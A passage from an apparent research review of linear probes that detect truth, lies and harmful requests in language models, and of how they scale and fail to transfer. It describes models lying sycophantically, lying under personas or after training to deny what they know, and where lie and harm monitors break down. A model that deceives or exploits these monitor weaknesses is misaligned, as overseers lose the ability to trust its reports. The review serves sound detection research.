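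Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Correctness Is a Direction*, though they interpret it differently. They computed the direction from wrong to right answers using fifty multiple-choice questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science and MMLU biology had a cosine similarity below 0.16, and the paper describes such directions as independent. Yet the science direction was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model's own probabilities at choosing answers to the biology questions. Azizian and colleagues measured AUROC directly, so their transfer failures are still real, but the angles between the probes don't explain them very well.

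Difficulty explains some of the failures. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder to check, using statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Performance had already dropped at three cities. With two, the model can check whether both cities are in the country without really counting. Similarly, arithmetic probes trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

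If a model can't finish a calculation by the end of the statement, it can't represent the statement as true or false there. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether their models could answer these questions, so the failures could come from poor arithmetic rather than from the truth direction. In that case a larger model might do better, but the largest they tested had about 9 billion parameters.

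### Instructions and conversations

The text around a statement also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones in the early and middle layers, and the original probes did much worse at some layers. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence also moved the direction, though by less. Such instructions also helped probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transfer to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, whereas transfer was weak without them.

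In *Exploring the Generalization of LLM Truth Directions on Conversational Formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. This suggests that some transfer failures depend on where the information is located when the text ends, and that researchers can fix them without using a different model.

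Armstrong and colleagues got worse results with free-form answers. They used a direction derived from short multiple-choice answers to pick the best of five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% that the model achieved by taking its most probable words.

### Sycophancy and role-play

The datasets so far contain mistakes and made-up falsehoods, but a lie detector would have to work when a model has a reason to say something false. Ying and colleagues tested probes on both kinds of falsehood, mostly using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote true and false claims of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of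 0.99 on facts about the world.

They then tested the probes on sycophantic lying. They asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie and compared it with replies where the expert had agreed with the model from the start. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, which is close to chance.

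A model that defers to a professor may have changed its mind, in which case it isn't lying. The model did switch answers more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but the professor might have persuaded it on those too.

Their other hard test began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Here the user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. AUROC was again about 0.55. On these labels, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 and one that tracked what the user expected would score 1, so the instruction disrupted the probes, which no longer tracked either one.

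von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar weakness with personas. Bürger is also one of the authors. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that were playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. A probe may partly be detecting that a prompt invites falsehoods, which is no help when every answer follows the same prompt.

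### Why a narrow dataset can miss a general direction

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. So one direction works on all of them, even though training on a single dataset often doesn't find it. Bürger and colleagues' result on negation is a simple case of this, since training only on affirmative statements doesn't penalize a probe for using f.

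Ying and colleagues extend this idea to a range of directions, some useful in nearly every domain, others in a few, and others in just one. To test it, they repeatedly trained probes on all the datasets and removed each resulting direction from the activations. The first direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 on every dataset. After they removed the shared directions, new probes still yielded directions that worked well on a single dataset but were close to guessing on the rest. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of shared and domain-specific directions, and how well it transfers depends on that mixture.

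It is tempting to conclude that the shared direction represents truth itself, but joint training doesn't show this.

A probe can succeed on several tasks by adding together a separate direction for each. Suppose two tasks have perpendicular truth directions, and each direction separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.98 on its own task. If the noise is the same in every direction, the sum of the two directions still gets an AUROC of 0.93 on both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found a similar result with seven datasets. A probe trained on all of them did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes, and about as well as their sum. They took this as evidence that the directions are separate.

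The reversed labels in the pretence test are another reason for caution. The joint probe has to score true statements above false ones in ordinary text but below them when the model is pretending to be dishonest, so it can't be detecting literal truth. It might be detecting something closer to honesty, or to whether a reply meets the user's expectations.

Leaving out a whole domain during training is a better test, since a sum of directions for other domains should not help with a new one. The general direction passed this test when Bürger and colleagues left out a topic. But when Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh, performance dropped substantially, and a probe with 16 specialized parts did no better. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which training on more than 40 datasets produced robust transfer to new tasks. Training on a broad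 enough set of data may therefore reveal a general direction that training on six tasks does not, but such a direction has strong support only for simple facts.

The model may not use the shared direction much either. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues shifted activations along different truth directions and measured how strongly the model favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. Shifting along domain-specific directions raised this measure slightly on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered it slightly.

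### Does transfer improve with size?

Few of these studies set out to measure the effect of size, and several can't tell us anything about it.

| Study | Models compared | Change in transfer with size |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Several families, 7B to 27B | Not a controlled comparison |
| Bao and colleagues, negation | Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B | Improved |
| Bao and colleagues, other tests | Llama 3.1 at 8B | One size only |
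| Azizian and colleagues | Three small models, from three families | Not tested |
| Ying and colleagues | Mainly Llama at 8B and 70B | Little change |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama at 3B and 8B, Gemma at 2B and 9B | Same limits at every size |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Llama at 1B and 8B, Qwen at 1.5B and 7B | Directions diverged in Llama and converged in Qwen |

Ying and colleagues' results on sycophancy give the least support to the idea that size helps. In base models, which have had no training as assistants, probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying at both 8B and 70B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. Assistant training therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.15, while increasing the number of parameters almost ninefold raised it by at most 0.03.

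In Armstrong and colleagues' models, separability within a task improved with size even where the directions for different tasks didn't become more alike. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 45% in the smaller Llama model to 59% in the larger one, and from 61% to 80% in the two Qwen models. The similarity between the science and biology directions rose to 0.31 in the larger Qwen model, but no pair of directions in the larger Llama model had a similarity above 0.10. As we have seen, these similarities are a weak guide to transfer, and the published transfer tests cover only the smaller models.

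*Did you lie?* covers the widest range of models, with 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four of its lie detectors, two of which are activation probes, did better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. The rank correlation between a detector's performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is the best evidence that detection improves with capability on more than simple factual statements, though it doesn't show that detection improves with size.

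The same detectors were much less reliable on models that had learned to lie through further training. One such model acted on a belief that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 (guessing gives 0.5) for the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities. All 13 of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether this kind of transfer would improve in a larger model.

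## Do harm probes also improve as models grow?

Wu and Wei trained probes for six tasks on 20 models from five families. Two of the tasks are to recognize false statements and harmful requests. The other four are to recognize harmful requests inside a jailbreak (text designed to make a model comply), harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads, content that violates a stated policy, and an assistant's agreement with a user's false claim (sycophancy). They used an all-layer probe, which reads every token at every layer, and a last-token probe, which reads only the last token at one layer.

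Probe error for harmful requests fell as a power law in model size, meaning that each doubling of the number of parameters cut the error by about the same percentage. In the Qwen2.5 models, the cut was about 25% for harmful requests and 14% for true and false statements. Few other studies can confirm the trend for harm. Of the five earlier probe studies that Wu and Wei compare with their own, only three varied model size: Marks and Tegmark's work on truth, *Representation Engineering* by Zou and colleagues (2023), and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* by He, Sel and colleagues (2026).

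In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues found directions for concepts by difference in means, a method that later work on harm still uses. They studied several behaviours and several model sizes, but they may not have compared sizes on harm, so this alone isn't evidence that harm probes improve as models grow.

### Three small comparisons

He et al. trained probes to detect requests for help with chemical weapons in Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without harmlessness constraints generated both the harmful and harmless training questions. The test data came from other sources, so the scores reflect some transfer to new data. The harmful test examples came from red-teaming challenges, in which people try to get forbidden help from a model, and the harmless ones came mostly from exams, chemistry benchmarks and real users'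 chats.

Their probe computes a linear score for each token from the activations at every layer. It averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows, which limits the influence of any one alarming word. They report log-space AUROC, which covers only thresholds that falsely flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless texts and gives extra weight to the strictest ones. Guessing scores about 2% and a perfect probe scores 100%. High scores are much harder to reach than with ordinary AUROC; on the 8B model, the same probe had an ordinary AUROC of 0.96 and a log-space AUROC of 76%.

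Two other studies compare model sizes, though that wasn't their main purpose. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a harm probe still works after the model is trained further, and found that it mostly does. The base models include Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", then applied them without retraining to OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

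In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) used two datasets to train probes to recognize social media posts about self-harm. Two of their four models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. A post that expresses distress is very different from a request for dangerous help, so the study is evidence about harm only in a broad sense.

| Study | Models | Test | Scores, smallest model first |
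|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B | Chemical weapons, log-space AUROC | 76.2%, 79.0%, 80.5% |
| Tsatsos | Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B | XSTest, on unseen types of prompt, AUROC | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Tsatsos | Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B | Transfer from XSTest to OR-Bench, AUROC | 0.70, 0.84 |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B | X-Sensitive posts, AUROC | 0.81, 0.80 |
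| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B | SH-Detection posts, AUROC | 0.95, 0.97 |

Scores rose with size on every test except X-Sensitive, where the difference is much smaller than the variation between test splits. The largest gain was in transfer to OR-Bench, where probe error fell from 0.30 to 0.16. We would expect this if the larger model represents harm in a more general form, as Marks and Tegmark suggested for truth.

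But this comparison covers only two models, and a third in the same study doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, had an AUROC of 0.75 on OR-Bench, higher than the 14B model's 0.70. Because it is specialized, it isn't simply a smaller version of the other two, but its result shows that something other than size can change transfer by several points.

Size also mattered less than the choice of probe or model family in He and colleagues' experiments. All three kinds of probe they tried improved with each increase in size within the Qwen3 family, and their own gained 4.3 points between 8B and 32B. But on the 8B model, their probe scored 12.6 points higher than one that gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Their method also scored 81.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, about as high as on Qwen3-32B. So if two models come from different families, their sizes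 are a poor guide to which one a harm probe will work better on.

### Harmless text that sounds harmful

A harm probe's score depends heavily on which harmless examples it has to reject. *Easy negatives* are harmless examples from an unrelated source, such as requests for health tips, and *hard negatives* resemble the harmful examples in topic or wording. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy for probes on 55 categories of harm in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it used easy negatives, which were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A probe that detected only dangerous topics could do well on this test.

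A probe's score can change greatly with the choice of harmless examples, even when the harmful ones stay the same. On Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues' probe had a log-space AUROC of 99.9% when the harmless texts were MMLU science questions and 69.9% when they were real users' questions about chemistry. They also built 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, around terms associated with biological weapons, and every probe did worse on these. Their probe wrongly flagged players' requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

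Tsatsos measured how often such errors would block a legitimate request. At the default threshold, the probes on the four base models flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. In the two general Qwen2.5 models, this false-alarm rate fell from 42% at 14B to 29% at 32B, while the share of toxic prompts caught rose from 70% to 81%.

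Thresholds also transferred badly from XSTest to OR-Bench. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Some of the remaining success didn't require a language model's activations. A classifier that used only short sequences of characters had an AUROC of 0.64 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.67 for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

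Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made the harmless requests even harder to distinguish by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and similar in form. Schwarz trained probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using blunt harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. AUROC was at least 0.996 on other AdvBench requests and the safe half of XSTest, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

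The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. Ranking the requests correctly within each pair doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will work across pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 3 also blocks the harmless one that scored 4.

Schwarz's probes easily separated the safe XSTest prompts from AdvBench requests, even though the safe prompts are meant to be hard negatives. How hard a harmless prompt is to distinguish depends on the harmful prompts it is compared with, so different studies that report results on XSTest may be measuring quite different things.

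The models' activations did contain the distinction that these probes missed, since probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs recovered it in all three models tested this way. A probe trained on easy negatives can mix harm with topic, as the probe in the Paris example mixed truth with association. Better training data may correct this without a larger model. The study doesn't isolate the effect of size, partly because other people had altered two of its smaller models to refuse less.

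### Hard negatives in other languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained harm probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With easy negatives, the probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives from XSTest, AUROC was still 0.993 in French, but it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56 in Amharic, which is close to guessing. Switching to hard negatives lowered AUROC by an average of 0.003 in English and 0.276 in these three languages, which have relatively little text available for training. The pattern was the same on Aya-Expanse-8B.

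Poor translation doesn't fully explain the losses. Translations into Telugu and Vietnamese were of similar quality by an automatic measure, but the loss was 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself is weaker in languages with less training text.

Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the test prompts in the other languages were translations of the training prompts. The probe had more than 3,500 weights but was trained on only 450 prompts, so it could have learned features of individual prompts instead of harm. Such a probe would work in French if each French translation produced activations similar to those of the English original. It would fail in Amharic if the model understood the translations poorly, regardless of what the model represents about harm. The result is still a good reason to distrust easy negatives,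 since tests using them barely revealed the problem.

The English score on XSTest, 0.997, is also much higher than the 0.88 to 0.93 that Tsatsos found in base models. Tsatsos always tested probes on types of prompt that were absent from their training data, whereas ordinary cross-validation allows similar prompts to appear in both the training and test data. The models differ too, but even Tsatsos's probes trained directly on chat models reached only 0.90 to 0.95.

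### Accuracy and distance between the classes

A probe can be highly accurate even when no single obvious direction separates the classes. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained a logistic regression probe on each model and calculated the difference-in-means direction. They measured separation along this direction with Cohen's d, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread within each class.

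Gemma-3-4B, the largest of the four models, had the highest AUROC on X-Sensitive but the lowest Cohen's d on both datasets. On SH-Detection, its AUROC was 0.97, about the same as Llama 3.2 3B's, but its d was 1.18, compared with 2.08 for Llama. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 1.18 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Logistic regression must therefore have found much better separation elsewhere in the activations.

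Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the information across many dimensions. They didn't rescale the activations first, so another possibility is that a few very large entries in Gemma's activations add noise to the difference-in-means direction. Either way, changing the type of probe can reverse a comparison between models, so evidence that logistic regression detects harm better in larger models doesn't show that difference-in-means does too.

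### Harmfulness and refusal

Harm is harder to test than truth because a request's label can change with its context and with whoever decides what is acceptable. Schwarz treats the label as a function of the text, the person's intent and the context, including whether they have authorization. A request to examine malware might come from a company's security team or from an attacker, and a probe that uses only the request's text can't distinguish the two. Datasets also use different labelling standards. XSTest labels prompts according to what a well-calibrated model should refuse, while OR-Bench relies on the judgements of a moderation process. Even with agreed labels, a probe may be detecting refusal, which models represent separately from harmfulness. Balani and Panda explain that a model can represent a prompt as harmless and still refuse it, or represent it as harmful and comply.

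If larger chat models refuse harmful requests more consistently, a probe that reads refusal will improve with size even if the representation of harm doesn't. Wu and Wei and Tsatsos reduce this risk by using base models, but they don't remove it, because Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, observed some refusals in Qwen models even before assistant training.

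The token position where activations are read also matters. Balani and Panda intended to measure harmfulness, but they read activations at the last token of the text that marks the start of the assistant's reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations in that region cluster by whether the model refuses. Some of the losses in Amharic and Swahili may therefore come from a weaker tendency to refuse in those languages.

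A fair test of a harm probe should compare it with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags benign prompts at the same rate as the model refuses them. As the title states, the monitors then do no better than the refusals. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss the harmful requests that the model would have answered.

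Labelling replies instead of requests creates a different problem for comparing model sizes, because each model writes its own replies. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models and found that most prompts labelled malicious received safe replies. Only 509 prompts led to a harmful reply from at least one model, and only 18 led to harmful replies from all seven. Larger models gave fewer harmful replies in the Qwen and Llama families, but the largest Gemma model gave the most in its family. A probe for harmful replies would have different positive examples in each model, so a difference in its score between models could come from the examples as well as from the activations.

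A model's harmful behaviour can also differ from how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of a 32B Qwen2.5 model on bad advice or insecure code. In preliminary probing, they found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model's assessment of itself as misaligned, so a probe trained on one would be a poor substitute for a probe trained on the other.

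### The missing test of transfer

A direct test would train harm probes on one dataset and apply them unchanged to several datasets built by other researchers, at many sizes of the same model. None of these studies does this. Wu and Wei test up to seven sizes in a family but fit their scaling laws to scores on held-out examples from the training datasets. Tsatsos uses an independent dataset but only two comparable sizes. The study by He and colleagues uses three sizes and several sources of harmless text, but all the harmful examples in its chemical tests come from one source.

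Such a test would need hard negatives, because with Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples, all of Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.94, which left little room for improvement. Researchers would also need to report false alarms at a fixed detection rate, alongside the results of a text-only classifier and the model's own refusals. XSTest and OR-Bench are public, so researchers could run a first version on families of open models without collecting new labels.

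## Does the trend reflect a better concept or something else that grows with size?

A larger model has higher-dimensional activations, usually more layers, and more factual knowledge than a smaller one, and any of these could improve a probe's score even if the model's concept of truth or harm were no better. To judge whether the trend reflects a better concept, we need to know why training would produce one and how much of the trend the other differences can explain.

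### Why would a model learn a truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more general concepts. This fits their visualizations but doesn't explain why a truth direction would form at all, since pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest as a reason that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

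One test of this idea used a toy model. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute for it, a second subject and an attribute for that one, such as "France", "Paris", "Churchill", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of attributes.

Suppose this list is very long and the model has memorized the correct attributes. If it can tell from the first pair that an example is true, it can predict the last token with certainty. If it can tell that the example is false, the best it can do is to spread its probability evenly over the list. A model that can't tell has to hedge, by putting probability ρ on the correct attribute and spreading the rest. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, so hedging costs an extra −log ρ in true examples and −log(1 − ρ) in false ones. The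 average cost is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit per example when ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99. A truth signal therefore always helps the model, but only a little when false statements are rare.

The simplest version of the toy model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalization step, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. After training, each subject subtracts itself from the average and adds its memorized attribute, while each attribute subtracts itself and adds the subject it belongs to. After "France Paris", these contributions cancel, at least partly. After "France Rome", "France" adds Paris and "Rome" adds Italy, so the contributions don't cancel and the vector is longer.

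A linear probe can't detect this length directly, because the leftovers point in different directions for different false pairs. Normalization solves this by changing the size of a fixed component. Suppose every activation has a fixed component of length 1, and the leftover at right angles to it has length 0 after a true pair and 2 after a false one. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 keeps the fixed component at 1 after a true pair but shrinks it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a false one, so a threshold on that component separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with weights of this form, a linear separator exists at the attribute token with normalization but not without it. The rescaling also raises the probability the model assigns to its memorized answer after a true pair, which lowers the loss.

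They then trained all the weights of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted them confidently even in false examples. The truth direction appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples), and around the same time the model became less confident after a false pair. Raising ρ delayed the truth direction, and it never appeared when there were no false examples.

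The evidence from real text and real models is suggestive. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels describe how an article presents an event, so an article that correctly reports that a meeting didn't take place contains a "false" event and no false statement. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work, went through the same two phases as the toy model. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations by the vector from the average false activation to the average true one raised the probability again.

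The toy model computes whether the stated attribute matches the one in memory. In a plain statement this is the same as truth, but in a negated statement it would be the opposite, like association in the Paris example. The training data contain no negation. So the experiment explains well why a signal that tracks truth in simple statements would be linear, but it doesn't explain the more general concept that Marks and Tegmark attribute to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that their mechanism is probably not the only one, and they didn't test the effect of size in pretrained models.

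Their account suggests that size could matter because larger models know more facts. The truth direction forms only after the model has memorized the facts, so a model that knows more of them should have a truth signal for more statements. That would make greater knowledge hard to separate from a better concept of truth.

### More dimensions

A probe can fit even random labels on up to about as many training examples as an activation has entries. Activations have 896 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8,192 in Qwen2.5-72B. If we labelled 5,000 statements at random, a probe on one layer of the 72B model could fit every label, while a probe on the 0.5B model almost certainly couldn't. Separability on the training set would therefore increase with size even if neither model represented truth.

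Wu and Wei dealt with this problem by scoring their probes on 36,000 examples that they had kept out of training. Their test statements about truth also cover relations that the training statements don't, such as who is married to whom.

A probe with more weights usually needs more labels to train. In Qwen2.5, the probe that reads every layer grew from 21,504 weights in the smallest model to 655,360 in the largest, yet it needed fewer labels to get halfway to its error floor. For a probe that reads only the last token at one layer, the weights increased from 896 to 8,192 while the labels needed fell from about 1,800 to 15, though the last figure is an extrapolation because the smallest training set had 32 labels. The larger models must therefore separate true from false more clearly relative to the noise, although a wider activation could also help on new examples in some less obvious way.

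We can also compare two models of the same width, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which both have 5,120 entries per activation. On harmful requests, a probe needed 5,500 labels to reach an error of 0.05 on the 14B model and 2,300 on the 32B model. Probes on the 32B model also needed fewer labels for the four remaining tasks other than truth, at every error target reached on both models. For truth, the probe on the 32B model needed more labels to reach an error of 0.15 (6,800 against 3,700) but fewer to reach 0.10 (9,900 against 17,000).

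Width also stays fixed while a single model trains, yet probe error can still fall by more than half. The developers of OLMo-3, a family of open models, released copies saved during pretraining. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes for truth on them, using a million labels each. In the 7B model, probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.111 in the finished base model.

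Greater width may also improve the activations themselves, by letting the model keep more features apart. Across model families, width predicts probe error about as well as the number of parameters does, since wider models nearly always have more parameters.

Wu and Wei also replaced the linear probe with more powerful probes, small neural networks, in 13 base models. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.004. If small models represented truth in a form that a flat boundary couldn't separate, the neural networks should have done better than the linear probe. They did almost no better, so activations seem to contain more information about truth as models grow, rather than representing it more linearly.

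### What a small model doesn't know

A model that has never learned where Bruce Darnell served can't represent a statement about his service as true or false. This is a serious problem for Wu and Wei's truth dataset, because they sampled subjects across all levels of fame to keep well-known people and places from dominating.

A rough calculation shows how much of the trend factual knowledge could explain. Suppose a model has learned a fraction k of the facts. For a fact it has learned, the probe gives the true version a high score and the false version a low one. For a fact it hasn't learned, both versions get a middling score plus noise. The probe then ranks a random true statement above a random false one unless the model has learned neither fact, in which case the ranking is right half the time. The probe's ranking error is therefore (1 − k)²/2.

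With a million labels, the all-layer probe had an error of 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. In this calculation, these errors correspond to knowing 40% and 67% of the facts. A plausible difference in knowledge would therefore produce the whole trend even if both models had a perfect concept of truth.

In Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the label records whether the claim is false. They tried to remove the effect of knowledge by keeping a fact only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered "yes" to the true version and "no" to the false one. They conclude that even the smallest model knows the facts they kept.

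I don't think the filter can support that conclusion. Only 71,708 pairs passed. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs the model judged, but the truth dataset has 575,922, so if the model judged them all, about 12.5% passed. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would pass 25%. One that said "yes" 85% of the time regardless of the statement would pass 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. Many of the facts in the dataset could therefore be lucky guesses. Counting the pairs where the model got both answers wrong would show how many, because guessing produces those as often as fully correct pairs.

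Probe error on the sycophancy data fell by about 25% with each doubling of model size, compared with 14% on the truth data. This would be strong evidence against the knowledge explanation if the filter had worked, but the larger models may have learned many of the facts that the smallest one guessed.

Better evidence comes from probes that score below chance. If a model merely lacks the relevant knowledge, AUROC should move towards 0.5 and not below it, with about half of the results landing above 0.5 by luck. Yet in Bao and colleagues' negation test, no topic had an AUROC above 0.5 in either version of Llama-2-7B. Similarly, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" are opposite in LLaMA-2-13B, which suggests that the model encodes which number is larger but lacks a single direction that works for both, at least at the layer Marks and Tegmark examined.

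Wu and Wei's truth data can't show this kind of improvement because all 37 sentence templates are affirmative. On such sentences, a probe that only detected whether a subject and an attribute go together would do as well as one that detected truth.

### Words that give away the label

Wu and Wei trained bag-of-words classifiers on public safety datasets. These classifiers used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, and otherwise ignored how the words fit together. Their AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on the 14 datasets where Wu and Wei could score them. The all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 on seven of these datasets with only 32 labels, and word cues may be a large part of the reason.

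Word cues could make scores rise with model size if larger models group related words better. A probe trained on a few slang terms for drugs might then detect others, even if the model has no concept of harm. Without this difference in grouping, word cues would probably raise scores at every size and hide a trend, because small models also encode which words they have read.

Minimal pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the truth data, a classifier that reads one statement at a time has an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names, because spelling is a clue. For example, the true statement gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as "Gen'ichi", and the false one gives it as "Angelo". The same kind of classifier reaches 0.61 on statements about subclasses. These are only two of the test relations, so they are unlikely to explain much of the trend for truth.

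The harm data are more worrying because Anthropic's Claude wrote both requests in each pair and favoured certain words on one side. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. For "own", the difference was 14,815 pairs in the opposite direction. Edits reduced these imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988 pairs. These are small in a dataset of 522,671 pairs, but a probe can combine many small cues.

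Some of the filters even introduce cues. Wu and Wei rejected a pair if the harmless request contained an evasive phrase such as "quietly" or "undetected", so in the remaining pairs these phrases can appear only in harmful requests. They also banned words such as "hack" and "steal" from the harmful requests, so these words can appear only in harmless ones. The test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs, so a probe that has partly learned how Claude writes harmless requests could still score well on held-out pairs.

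The policy task partly controls for alarming content. Both examples in a pair show the same content with a different policy clause, and the label records whether the content violates that clause, so a probe that only detects alarming content can't separate them. Probe error still fell with size in all five model families. In Qwen2.5, however, it fell more slowly than on any other task, and in Gemma-4 it fell by only about 3% per doubling of model size. We would expect this if word cues contributed to the steeper trend on harmful requests, where error in Qwen2.5 fell by 25% per doubling. But the policy labels come from a mixture of human votes and automated judgements, so noise in the labels may also have slowed the improvement.

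Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, in which a probe must learn labels assigned to words at random. If probes learned these labels better in larger models too, part of the trend would reflect how clearly the models encode individual words.

### Layers, positions and scores

The choice of layer can make the trend look stronger than it is. When Wu and Wei trained last-token probes for truth at every layer of the Qwen2.5 models, the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through. Using the last layer instead of the best one increased the error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but only 0.018 in the 72B model. A study that used only the last layer would therefore overstate the difference in error between these two models by 0.066.

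The choice of token has a similar effect. The last-token probe reads a formatting token after the statement, and a small base model may not have gathered the relevant information there. With a million labels, probing every token and layer instead lowered the error by 0.08 in the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. Assistant training, which doesn't change a model's size, also helps the last-token probe. With 100,000 labels, the probe's error was 13% to 40% lower in the Qwen2.5 chat models than in the base models. This training probably adds few facts about Wikipedia subjects, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the base models' error. The chat models may have learned to prepare an answer at the last token.

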